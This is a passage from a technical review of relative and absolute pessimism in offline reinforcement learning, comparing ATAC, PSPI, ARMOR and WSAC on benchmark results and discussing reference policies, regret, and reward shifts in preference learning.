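Cheng and colleagues (2022) came closest to a controlled comparison. They ran ATAC against ATAC₀, which uses the same code but replaces the relative term in the critic's loss with the policy's predicted value at the initial state, $f(s_0,\pi)$. Both learners imitated the data for 100 epochs, then trained for another 900. For each method and each of 24 datasets, they chose $\beta$ by testing policies in the simulator, which a purely offline learner cannot do. The scores are medians over ten runs, averaged here by type of dataset.

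| Datasets | Behaviour policy | ATAC, last policy | ATAC₀, last policy | ATAC, best checkpoint | ATAC₀, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random (3) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| Locomotion, medium and medium-replay (6) | 34 | 79 | 77 | 82 | 81 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert (3) | 71 | 107 | 64 | 108 | 80 |
| Hand, human and cloned (8) | 63 | 13 | 17 | 23 | 30 |
| Hand, expert (4) | 101 | 115 | 80 | 125 | 120 |

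Based on the last policy's score, ATAC did better on 17 datasets, ATAC₀ did better on five, and they tied on two. Only three of the five, pen-human, door-human and pen-cloned, appear as exceptions in the paper's text. The other two are in its table of results, where ATAC₀ leads by 18.2 to 17.5 on hopper-random and by 94.8 to 85.6 on hopper-medium. The hopper-medium scores overlap across runs, with the middle half ranging from 78 to 92 for ATAC and from 83 to 100 for ATAC₀.

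ATAC scored about 10 points higher than ATAC₀ on average across the 24 datasets, but its median lead was only about 1 point. The whole net advantage comes from the seven datasets that contain expert data, where ATAC led by 39 points on average. On the other 17, ATAC₀ led by about 1 point on average. The two largest gaps were on hopper-medium-expert, where ATAC scored 111.9 and ATAC₀ 46.5, and halfcheetah-medium-expert, where they scored 94.8 and 39.7.

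Part of this advantage comes from stability. On the expert hand datasets, ATAC₀ usually reached a good policy and then got worse. The gap between the methods is 36 points for the last policy but 5 for the best of nine checkpoints. On door-expert, the middle half of ATAC₀'s final scores ranges from 9 to 80. Stability matters offline because nobody can pick the best checkpoint without testing policies.

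On the two datasets with the largest gaps, ATAC₀'s best final policy came from $\beta = 0$, where training never uses the recorded rewards, so no positive $\beta$ in the grid improved on training without rewards. This looks more like a failure in training the absolute critic than a case of the two objectives having different best policies.

### A second comparison

A year later, Li, Misra and colleagues ran both forms again in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They mainly studied what happens when the recorded rewards are wrong, but they also trained each method on the true rewards. They chose $\beta$ from four values using two trial runs, then reported averages over ten new runs, so the runs used to choose a setting were not also used to judge it.

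The critic in their absolute method, which they call PSPI after the theoretical algorithm, lowers the policy's predicted value at every recorded state, whereas ATAC₀'s critic does so only at the initial state. Li and colleagues found that lowering the value at every recorded state worked better when episodes last longer than the discount factor's effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, yet an episode can last 1,000 steps. Lowering only the initial state's value therefore does little to make the critic pessimistic about most of the episode. ATAC's critic already averages over all recorded states, so the 2022 comparison changed both whether the recorded action's value is subtracted and where the critic is pessimistic.

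| Dataset | ATAC, 2022 | ATAC₀, 2022 | ATAC, 2023 | PSPI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 94.8 | 39.7 | 91.5 | 86.7 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 46.5 | 104.2 | 108.9 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 114.2 | 104.9 | 105.9 | 110.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 53.3 | 36.8 | 51.2 | 49.4 |
| hopper-medium | 85.6 | 94.8 | 84.8 | 94.5 |

The large gaps on medium-expert data nearly vanished. Over 15 locomotion datasets, ATAC averaged 72.6 and PSPI 73.5, and each scored higher on about half. On 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects, both methods succeeded about 73% of the time on average. Li and colleagues changed the training length and the limits on the critic's targets as well as the critic, so the new critic may not explain the whole difference. They also did not repeat the experiments on D4RL's robot hand, where ATAC₀ had been least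 stable. Still, a relative objective does not seem necessary for high scores on these tasks, which agrees with the similar theoretical rates for the two forms.

### Sweeps over β

Cheng and colleagues tested the theory's stronger claim for the relative form, which concerns badly chosen settings, by running both of their methods over a grid of $\beta$ values from 0 to 256 and comparing each run's best checkpoint with the behaviour policy. On the locomotion and expert hand datasets, ATAC generally outperformed the behaviour policy until $\beta$ became very large. On one hopper dataset, it did so for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while ATAC₀ did so only in a narrow band.

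This is the best experimental evidence for robust improvement, but it has two weaknesses. First, a run passes if any of its nine checkpoints is good, but a user who cannot test the checkpoints would deploy the last one. Second, the absolute critic tested is again the one that uses only the initial state. PSPI has a better absolute critic, but Li and colleagues report its scores only at the $\beta$ they selected, so their results don't show whether that critic is also safe only in a narrow range of $\beta$.

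A second table in the 2022 paper removes the choice of checkpoint. It covers every policy that ATAC produced between epochs 100 and 900, at nine values of $\beta$ and over ten runs, or about 72,000 policies per dataset. Each policy's score is

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\mu)}{|J(\mu)|},$$

so −0.2 means a loss of a fifth of the behaviour policy's return.

Excluding the human and cloned datasets, the median score is positive on 11 of the remaining 16. The five negative medians are all on datasets with expert data: −0.1 on hopper-medium-expert, −0.2 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, door-expert and relocate-expert, and −0.6 on hammer-expert. When the behaviour policy is already expert, a learned policy can improve on it only slightly but can do much worse. Many policies can also fail even when the median is good. On walker2d-medium-replay, the median policy's return was 4.5 times the behaviour policy's,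 but about 30% of the policies lost nearly all of the behaviour policy's return.

Cheng and colleagues report that, on the weaker datasets, over 60% of policies keep at least 80% of the behaviour policy's performance. On hammer-expert, however, half of the policies lost 60% or more. The table includes unfinished training and very large $\beta$, so these losses do not contradict the theorem, which assumes a suitable $\beta$ and accounts for incomplete optimisation in a separate error term. But they show that the neural-network version can perform well below its reference. There is no matching table for ATAC₀, so these results don't show whether the absolute form fails more often.

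ATAC fails most clearly on the human and cloned datasets, where its median scores range from −0.9 to −1.3. Choosing $\beta$ in the simulator did not fix this. On relocate-human, ATAC still scored 0.1, while the demonstrators scored 86.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators fall outside the policy class, which contains only policies that depend on the current state alone. A proper test would give the policy a memory and check whether the improvement returns.

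### A reference from outside the data

Bhardwaj and colleagues removed that obstacle on the same hand datasets by supplying a reference that the learner could certainly copy. They tested ARMOR, the model-based relative method, on the medium and medium-replay datasets for the three locomotion tasks and the human and cloned datasets for the four hand tasks, 14 datasets in all. The reference imitated the expert dataset for the same task, so it often took actions that the learner's data did not contain. On 12 of the 14 datasets, the reference was better than anything ARMOR had learned from the data alone.

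ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and strictly better on five. "No worse" means that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient test and easier to pass when results are noisy. The learner's policy was also a correction added to the reference's action, so a learner that barely changed anything would have passed every time. The five clear improvements are better evidence that ARMOR learned something, particularly because a near-expert reference leaves little room for improvement. The results on the eight human and cloned datasets also show that a relative learner trained on such data need not fall below its reference. This supports the policy-class explanation for ATAC's failure there, although ARMOR also differs from ATAC in other ways.

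The correction was safer than starting from an imitation of the reference, which kept up with it on hopper, walker2d and hammer but not on some other tasks. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues used a correction in ordinary offline learning, with a policy imitating the dataset as the reference, the score fell from 101.4 to 65.3 on hopper-medium and from 118.8 to 51.0 on hammer-expert.

They also tried two very weak references on the six locomotion datasets. One imitated random behaviour, and the other chose between the smallest and largest action in the data with equal probability. Testing ten values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1,000 gave 120 average scores. The learner matched or beat the reference in 118 of them and fell short by less than a point in the other two. Beating a reference that scores about zero is not hard, so the amount by which the learner improved on it is more interesting.

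| Dataset | Best score, random reference | Best score, coin-flip reference | Score when the reference imitates the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 40.8 | 37.0 | 101.4 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 57.6 | 79.5 | 97.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 23.6 | 55.9 | 90.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 1.2 | 19.1 | 54.2 |

With the random reference on hopper-medium, ARMOR scored 1.3 at $\beta = 0.01$, about the same as the reference, and between 20 and 41 once $\beta$ reached 1. Raising $\beta$ therefore worked as intended, moving the learner from copying the reference towards using the data. But even with the best $\beta$, ARMOR scored less than half of what was achievable. The reference probably affected both where training started and what it maximised, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

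None of these tests compares ARMOR with an absolute version of itself. The closest comparison is with RAMBO, a 2022 method that also trains its model adversarially, but to minimise the policy's total reward. ARMOR scored higher than RAMBO's published results on all six hopper and walker2d datasets in the comparison and lower on all three halfcheetah datasets. RAMBO used several models where ARMOR used one, and much more compute, so the differences can't be attributed to the objective.

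An ablation suggests that benchmark scores depend less on the adversarial model than the theory does. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the model only to fit the data and relied on the critics alone for pessimism. On seven of nine locomotion datasets, the score stayed within about three points of the full method's or rose slightly. It dropped on the other two, from 97.1 to 82.7 on hopper-medium-replay and from 85.6 to 78.4 on walker2d-medium-replay. This simplified version can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, but such failures rarely show up on the benchmark.

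### Good scores from wrong rewards

The main experiment of Li and colleagues raises a more general doubt about what such benchmarks measure. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, trained five offline methods on the altered data, and scored the policies by the true rewards. Each cell below gives ATAC's score first and PSPI's second.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | True rewards | All zero | Negated |
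|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 84.8 / 94.5 | 94.0 / 88.4 | 91.5 / 89.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 86.8 / 87.7 | 76.6 / 71.2 | 72.7 / 77.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 / 101.4 | 65.7 / 32.4 | 48.1 / 31.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 51.2 / 49.4 | 43.1 / 43.0 | 41.4 / 42.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 / 86.7 | 46.4 / 52.6 | 41.0 / 42.2 |

On hopper-medium, a learner trained with a reward that penalised moving forward still scored twice as high as the behaviour policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". Pessimism makes a learner avoid situations that are missing from the data. In the hopper data, recording stops when the body falls, so the only way to remain among recorded situations for long is to stay upright, and longer recordings also tend to have higher scores. Halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length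 doesn't indicate which behaviour scores well. Learners trained there with wrong rewards did no better than imitation, and did much worse on the mixed medium-expert data.

In their theory, a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever reward it is given while staying within the data. If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal, the reward hardly matters. The proof covers two relative methods, ATAC and ARMOR, as well as PSPI and several other absolute methods, so the effect comes from pessimism in general.

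Two details make the results somewhat less surprising. Li and colleagues used the true score to choose each method's setting, so the true reward still played a part. They also deleted the recorded steps in which the body fell, so that falling would not look like a safe place to stop. On hopper-random, ATAC scored 5.6 with the original data and 30.5 with negated rewards, but deleting the falls while keeping the true rewards raised its score to 18.8. On hopper-medium-replay, the deletion cut CQL's score from 79.7 to 4.4 with the rewards still correct, so CQL's failure there under wrong rewards is weak evidence about the effect of rewards.

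Even so, the finding makes it hard to treat PSPI's lead of about 10 points on hopper-medium as proof that the absolute form is better at maximising reward, because ATAC closed nearly all of that gap when its rewards were set to zero. The lead itself may well be real, since it appeared in both years under different versions of the absolute critic. The $\beta$ sweeps on hopper call for the same caution, because staying above the behaviour policy is an easy test on a dataset where ATAC beats that policy by 50 points without any rewards.

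Li and colleagues recommend also training every method on wrong rewards, to measure how much of its score comes from the data alone. Their index is the best achievable score divided by the difference between that score and the worst of the three wrong-reward scores. If the best achievable score is 100 and the worst wrong-reward score is 90, the index is 10, and the dataset is a poor test of reward maximisation. Datasets where wrong rewards lower the score, such as the three medium-replay ones and halfcheetah-medium-expert, are more informative. With true rewards, ATAC and PSPI scored within about a point of each other on the medium-replay datasets, and ATAC was 5 points ahead on halfcheetah-medium-expert.

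The instinct can also serve as a crude safety method. On 16 datasets that record a separate cost for dangerous behaviour, Li and colleagues deleted every step with a cost and ran the ordinary algorithms on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets and PSPI on six. The best specialised safe method for each dataset, which had access to all the data, stayed within it on seven. Each result comes from only three runs, and both ATAC and PSPI had costs several times the limit on tasks that involve moving in a circle.

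### Adding safety constraints

Relative pessimism can also handle costs explicitly. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner two adversarial critics. One makes the policy's reward look low compared with the reference's, and the other makes its cost look high. The method, WSAC, then maximises

$$\text{worst-case gain in reward} \;-\; \lambda \cdot \max(\text{worst-case increase in cost},\,0).$$

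The learner gets no credit for reducing cost below the reference's, so it cannot use extra safety to make up for lower reward. With unlimited data and the behaviour policy as the reference, the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the reference for any $\beta \ge 0$, and its cost exceeds the larger of zero and the reference's cost by at most $1/\lambda$. Reward and cost are both averages per step. This guarantee is relative to the reference, so if the reference is unsafe, the learned policy may be equally unsafe.

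Wei and colleagues tested WSAC on four simulated tasks, where a cost above 1 counts as unsafe. WSAC was the only method that stayed within the limit on all four.

| Task | Imitation: reward / cost | WSAC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.27 |
| CarCircle | 0.57 / 1.43 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| PointButton | 0.26 / 1.75 | 0.13 / 0.67 |
| PointPush | 0.13 / 0.67 | 0.07 / 0.52 |

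WSAC had the highest reward of any safe method on the first three tasks, though by only 0.01 on CarCircle and PointButton. On PointButton and PointPush, it earned about half as much reward as plain imitation of the data. Imitation was unsafe on PointButton, but it was already safe on PointPush, so WSAC did not show the promised improvement in reward there. In a second set of tests, which averaged over three cost limits, WSAC was again safe on every task, but on PointPush another safe method earned three times as much reward (0.21 against 0.07).

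The tested program is also simpler than the one in the theorems. For the experiments, Wei and colleagues replaced A-Crab's weighted average of Bellman errors with the squared error that ATAC uses. They set $\beta$ separately for reward and cost on each task and inflated the cost estimate as an extra precaution, so some of the safety may come from tuning.

Their ablation, on a small problem with a cost limit of 0.1, removed one component at a time. Without the Bellman penalty, the average cost rose from 0.014 to 0.323 and the average reward fell from 0.788 to 0.684. Removing either the special treatment of cost increases or the no-regret policy update changed neither average. No variant used an absolute critic, so the experiments show that a relative method can respect cost limits, but not whether the comparison with a reference is what makes it safe.

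## Which reference should be chosen, and how far can it be improved?

Relative pessimism takes a reference and returns a policy that does no worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that running ARMOR repeatedly, with each result as the next reference, cannot keep improving the policy until it is the best that any algorithm can learn offline.

An exact solver finds the whole guaranteed gain in one run. Suppose the first run returns a policy that beats the original reference by at least 1.5 under every model in the uncertainty set. If another policy beat that one by at least 0.5 under every model, it would beat the original reference by at least 2, and the first run would have returned it instead. A second run, with the first run's policy as the reference, can therefore help only if the first stopped short of the optimum, or if new data or a smaller radius has since shrunk the set.

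### The fixed-point lemma

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a policy a fixed point if relative pessimism, given that policy as its reference, can return it unchanged. This happens when no other policy has a positive worst-case gain over it. Their lemma, which first appeared in the 2022 version of the work by Xie and colleagues, shows how common such policies are. Take any group $\mathcal{N}$ of models from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$, and give each model $M$ in the group any number $\psi(M)$. Then every policy that solves

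$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \mathcal{N}}\ \left[J_M(\pi) + \psi(M)\right]$$

is a fixed point.

Let $\pi$ solve this problem, and suppose that some $\bar\pi$ beats $\pi$ by at least $g > 0$ under every model in $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$. The same then holds for every model in $\mathcal{N}$. Adding $\psi(M)$ to both policies' values does not change these gaps, so the minimum for $\bar\pi$ is at least $g$ higher than the minimum for $\pi$. But $\pi$ has the highest minimum, so no such $\bar\pi$ exists.

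Conversely, if $\pi$ is a fixed point, it solves the problem with $\psi(M) = -J_M(\pi)$ and $\mathcal{N}$ equal to the whole set. Corollary 10 lists four kinds of policy that relative pessimism cannot improve.

| Policy | Models in $\mathcal{N}$ | $\psi(M)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pessimism | All | 0 |
| Relative pessimism, with any reference | All | Minus the reference's value under $M$ |
| Minimax regret | All | Minus the best value under $M$ |
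| Best policy for one model | That model only | 0 |

The last row includes the optimistic policy, which is the best policy for the most favourable model in the set. In the earlier four-policy example, that policy is D. With D as the reference, switching to R, B or C loses 6, 4.5 or 8 respectively under model 1. Any lottery that includes one of them also loses under model 1, so D remains the chosen policy, even though R would earn more under model 2.

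A fixed point can still be a poor choice. The lemma rules out only policies that another policy beats under *every* model. In the commuter example, the coin flip is a fixed point because the bus, though never slower, is no faster in the worst case.

Using the reference as a constraint would settle such ties. The learner would maximise value under its best estimate, choosing only among policies that fall short of the reference by at most a set tolerance under every model. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes SPIBB as an approximate solution to a problem of this kind. With a tolerance of zero and any estimate that gives the bus some chance of being on time, the learner would choose the bus.

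### The reference as part of the goal

The best policy for the best-fitting model is a fixed point at every radius, because that model is always in the set. In the example that introduced pessimism, suppose the reference always takes action 2, which looked best only by luck. Relative pessimism keeps this reference because no other policy is guaranteed to improve on it. The learner does no worse than the reference, but it still relies on a lucky estimate, which pessimism was supposed to prevent.

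Bhardwaj and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because the designer chooses the goal by choosing the reference. They add that ARMOR therefore includes return maximisation and regret minimisation as special cases. That is true, but it usually helps little in practice, because to get either one the user would first have to solve that problem and use its solution as the reference.

A better reference raises the lower bound on the learned policy's value, but it does not always lead to a better policy. The next table uses the earlier three-action problem, with true rewards of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 and independent intervals at $r = 1$.

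| Reference | Reference earns | Guaranteed gain | Learned policy | Learned policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Always action 3 | 0.90 |
| Behaviour policy | 0.48 | 0.09 | 30% action 2, 70% action 3 | 0.84 |
| Always action 2 | 0.70 | 0 | Unchanged | 0.70 |
| 30% action 2, 70% action 3 | 0.84 | 0 | Unchanged | 0.84 |
| Always action 3 | 0.90 | 0 | Unchanged | 0.90 |

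The worst reference leads to the best policy because the learner can safely abandon action 1 but not action 2, whose interval overlaps with action 3's. In the fourth row, a second run starting from the behaviour policy's result brings no improvement and stays at 0.84.

However, choosing a bad reference on purpose would be risky. The guaranteed value, which is the reference's value plus the guaranteed gain, is 0.45 in the first row and 0.70 in the third. The first learner did well only because its estimates happened to be right.

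For full decision processes, Petrik and colleagues bound the learned policy's shortfall from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by the smaller of two quantities:

$$\min\left\{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}),\ \ \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\bar e(\pi^*) + \bar e(\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right\}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\bar e(\pi)$ is the average allowance for error in the transition probabilities over the situations that $\pi$ visits. If the reference is excellent, the first quantity is small regardless of the data, but there is little room for improvement. If the reference is poor, only the second quantity can be small, and only if the model is accurate for both the reference and the optimal policy. If the data also cover the poor reference poorly, both quantities are large. The learned policy is still guaranteed to do no worse than the reference, but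 we can infer almost nothing from this about how good it will be.

### Return, regret and the case for pessimism

Bhardwaj and colleagues separated return from regret partly in response to a result in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) that appears to undermine the whole case for pessimism.

Xiao and colleagues study a problem with one state and $k$ actions. The learner has $n_i$ noisy observations of action $i$ and must choose a single action. Its regret is the mean reward of the best action minus that of the chosen one, averaged over the datasets it might have received. They consider rules that pick the action with the highest

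$$\hat R(i) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat R(i)$ is the observed average. A negative $c$ gives a pessimistic rule, a positive $c$ an optimistic one, and $c = 0$ a neutral rule that trusts the averages.

No algorithm's worst-case regret can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-tried action. All of these rules provably achieve that rate up to a logarithmic factor, as long as $|c|$ is no larger than an ordinary confidence interval would require.

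The reason is that a pessimist's and an optimist's largest mistakes are similar in size, although they occur in different problems. Suppose one action has 10,000 observations and another has 100, so we know the second action's mean only to within about 0.1. A pessimist may fail to choose the second action when it is better by about 0.1, while an optimist may choose it when it is worse by about the same amount.

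Xiao and colleagues then prove that no algorithm can be nearly the best on every individual problem. The proof uses two mirror-image problems with two actions each. A rule biased towards the first action does extremely well on one problem and badly on the other, and no single rule can do as well on both as the best rule for each.

They argue for pessimism instead on the grounds that a pessimistic rule needs only one well-sampled good action, while an optimistic rule needs many observations of every action worse than some good one. If a random half of ten actions are well sampled and the rest have one observation each, the pessimistic rule has the better regret bound in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, that lower limit falls to 50%. These figures compare only bounds, but in simulations the pessimistic rule was also the best of the three in a growing share of problems as the number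 of actions rose.

Xiao and colleagues also propose dividing the regret in each problem by the difficulty of predicting the best action's value when it is known which action is best. On this scale, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the other two can do arbitrarily worse. The criterion favours pessimism by design, because it requires low regret where the data are informative about the best action, so they present it as a description of when pessimism helps.

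Bhardwaj and colleagues object that the test judges rules about return by their regret, and this objection has some force. In the four-policy example, the absolute choice also had the highest worst-case regret. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, support the same view in a setting where the learner starts with a probability distribution over models. They show that choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound is a poor way to minimise regret there, and they get better guarantees and results by minimising regret directly.

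But the mismatch does not fully explain the tie. The lower bound of Xiao and colleagues applies to every algorithm, so even one that is pessimistic about regret could beat the three rules by no more than a logarithmic factor. The test is too coarse to distinguish the algorithms, since the least-tried action determines the result for all of them. Xiao and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

Narrowing the range of problems makes the test more informative without changing the measure. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) also measures regret, but considers only problems where the best action makes up at least a fixed share of the data. If the required share is one half or less, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. An optimistic rule can still fail on these problems, however much data there is, because a bad action with a single observation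 may keep the highest upper bound.

The ranking changes again if the learner can keep experimenting. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025), the optimistic rule has the best possible worst-case regret. The pessimistic rule may never pick the best action. This happens if that action has the fewest offline records, the other actions have fixed rewards, and the learner doesn't pick the best action first.

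### Comparing the practical candidates

A user with no ideal reference can choose among four common candidates.

| Reference | The learned policy does no worse than | How well the data cover the reference | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | The policy that collected the data | Fully, with a coefficient of 1 | Recorded actions for ATAC, the policy itself for ARMOR |
| Cloned policy | The clone, which may be worse than the original | Well, unless its errors lead it elsewhere | Enough recorded episodes to imitate |
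| Deployed system | The system already in use | Well only if it behaves like the data collector | Its action in any state |
| Hand-written rule | The rule, good or bad | Unknown until checked | None beyond the rule |

The behaviour policy is the safest reference for competing with other well-covered policies, because it adds almost nothing to the data requirement. But it can be the wrong standard. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot whose data come from activities unrelated to the new task, where the behaviour policy would perform so poorly that matching it would be meaningless.

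Cloning is the usual substitute when nobody has the behaviour policy itself, for instance when the data come from doctors or human operators. Simão and colleagues prove that any method with an improvement guarantee keeps it when the baseline is a clone, with an extra possible loss of

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $N$ is the number of recorded episodes and $\delta'$ sets the confidence level. No choice of pessimism setting removes this term. If it could disappear, a user could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had collected it, and expect to improve on that policy.

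The term is large even for small problems. With 50 states, four actions, 2,000 episodes and $\delta' = 0.05$, it equals 78% of the largest possible value. Longer episodes don't reduce it, because it depends on the number of episodes, not steps.

In practice, cloning loses less performance than this. Simão and colleagues tested it on a simulated helicopter whose behaviour policy scored 2.27 on average. A neural network trained to imitate that policy scored 1.47 with 3,000 recorded steps and 1.88 with 10,000. They used the clone as the baseline for Soft-SPIBB, a version of SPIBB that limits how far the policy may move from the baseline where data are scarce.

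With 3,000 steps, the learned policy beat the behaviour policy's average in 76% of runs when it started from the clone, and in 99% when it started from the true policy. With 10,000 steps, the figures were 99.6% and 100%. Soft-SPIBB does not maximise the relative objective, so these rates may not hold for ARMOR. But the clones scored low, so any method guaranteed only to match a clone could score low too.

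A deployed system is the natural reference when the goal is to replace it. If the system also collected the data, the data fully cover its behavior, and its performance gives the user a meaningful guaranteed minimum. If it did not, ARMOR can still guarantee a policy that is no worse, but only if the learner can query the system for its actions in situations missing from the data. A hand-written rule is easy to query, but it may perform very poorly, which would make the guarantee weak. In ARMOR's tests with a coin-flip rule as the reference, the learned policy usually performed far below what the data could support.

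A user with two good candidates cannot generally guarantee doing at least as well as both. In the four-policy example, this would require a value of at least 12 under model 1 and at least 4 under model 2. Because C and D are the best policies under the two models, the best compromise is the minimax-regret lottery, which falls 1.73 short of the better candidate under each model. Requiring a policy to match more and more references therefore turns relative pessimism into regret minimisation, and the guarantee of doing no worse is lost.

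## Why does learning from preferences need a reference?

Subtracting a reference is optional when a dataset records rewards, but some kind of reference is hard to avoid when it records only which of two answers people preferred. Comparisons show that one answer is better than another, but not how good either is. Comparisons alone therefore cannot provide the lower bound on a policy's total reward that absolute pessimism maximises.

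### The missing zero point

Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same number $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no preference probability, because

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Adding a shift $c(x)$ to the reward $r(x,y)$ does not change the probability of any preference dataset, so no number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt can distinguish the two rewards. Ranking several answers does not help. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the next-best answer with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. The factor $e^{c(x)}$ appears in the numerator and denominator of every pick and cancels. Comparing answers to different prompts would help a little, because $c(x)$ would have to be the same for those prompts,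 but that shared constant would still be undetermined.

A reference answer gives the scores a starting point. If $p$ is the probability that $y$ beats a reference answer $y_0$, the Bradley-Terry model implies

$$r(x,y) = r(x,y_0) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

*PITA* (2025), a method for aligning language models while they generate text, uses this formula to replace rewards with preference probabilities. The reward of $y_0$ itself remains unknown.

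A learner that trusts a single reward estimate does not need to know $c(x)$, because adding it changes the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) accordingly counts a preference model as identifiable if unlimited data would reveal a reward function that leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true one, even if the numbers differ. The shift becomes a problem when the learner uses an uncertainty set, because the set contains all the shifted copies of a reward function at once.

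### What shifts do to the worst case

The steps in this subsection are derivations, not published results. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that fit the comparisons to within some radius. Shifted copies of a reward function $r$ fit the comparisons exactly as well as $r$ does, so if $r$ is in $\mathcal{R}$, every shifted copy that the reward class allows is also in $\mathcal{R}$, whatever the radius.

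If the reward class allows every shift, the adversary can lower all rewards without limit. Every policy's worst-case value is then minus infinity, so absolute pessimism cannot rank the policies.

The usual remedy is to force rewards into a range such as $[0,R]$. The adversary can then lower the scores for a prompt only until its worst answer scores zero. As long as the class contains these shifted copies,

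$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\min_{y'}r(x,y')\Big].$$

The right side measures improvement over the worst answer, even though the left side looks absolute. The worst answer is a hidden reference that can change with the reward function, as the best policy does in minimax regret.

A designer can instead fix the level by giving some answer $y_0$ a score of zero on every prompt. Since $r(x,y)$ then equals $r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)$, absolute pessimism becomes relative pessimism with a reference that always answers $y_0$. The learned policy is guaranteed to do no worse than this reference, which may be very poor.

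To see how much this convention matters, suppose there is one prompt with two answers, A and B, and people prefer A in 60 of 100 comparisons. The 95% Hoeffding interval for A's win rate runs from about 46% to 74%, so A's lead in reward lies between −0.14 and 1.02. Every row of the table uses these data and applies absolute pessimism.

| Convention | Hidden reference | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
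| Rewards can shift freely | None | Any, since all score minus infinity |
| The worse answer scores 0 | Whichever answer is worse | Any, since all score 0 |
| B scores 0 | B | Always B |
| A scores 0 | A | Always A |
| The two scores average 0 | A fair coin flip | A fair coin flip |
| The better answer scores 0 | Whichever answer is better | A 88% of the time |

In the second row, the adversary picks the reward function under which A and B are equally good, so both score zero. In the last row, a policy's score is minus its regret, so absolute pessimism becomes minimax regret. If people had preferred A in 240 of 400 comparisons, A's lead would be at least 0.13, and A would be chosen in every row except the first. The convention therefore matters most when the data are inconclusive, which is when pessimism is supposed to help.

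The range $[0,R]$ also gives a weak guarantee. The usual argument for pessimism bounds the learner's shortfall from a rival policy by the error in estimating how much more reward the rival earns than the answer with the lowest true reward. For a language model, that answer is probably gibberish that nobody would show to a human judge, so the bound could be useless even if the data covered all the sensible answers well.

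### A reference vector

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, deal with the problem by subtracting a fixed vector. Their reward is linear, $r(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of known features and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. The learner maximises

$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_s\left[\theta^\top\big(\phi(s,\pi(s))-v\big)\right],$$

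where $\Theta$ is the uncertainty set and $v$ is the reference vector.

Their example has one state and two actions, with features $(1,1)$ for action 0 and $(1,0)$ for action 1. Both actions have the same first feature, so comparisons carry no information about its weight, which acts as a reward shift. The worst case subtracts from each action's estimated reward the radius of $\Theta$ times

$$\left\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\phi(s,a)-v\big)\right\|,$$

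where $\Sigma$ summarises the feature differences between compared actions and $\lambda$ is a small stabilising constant. With $v=0$ and $\lambda=0.01$, this norm is 10.05 for action 0 and 10 for action 1, and both numbers grow without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. If $v$ is the feature vector of action 1, they drop to about 1 and 0.

The bound on the learner's shortfall contains the same norm, evaluated at the features of the best policy or any other policy the learner is compared with. Without a reference vector, this bound can be arbitrarily loose even though people have compared the two actions many times.

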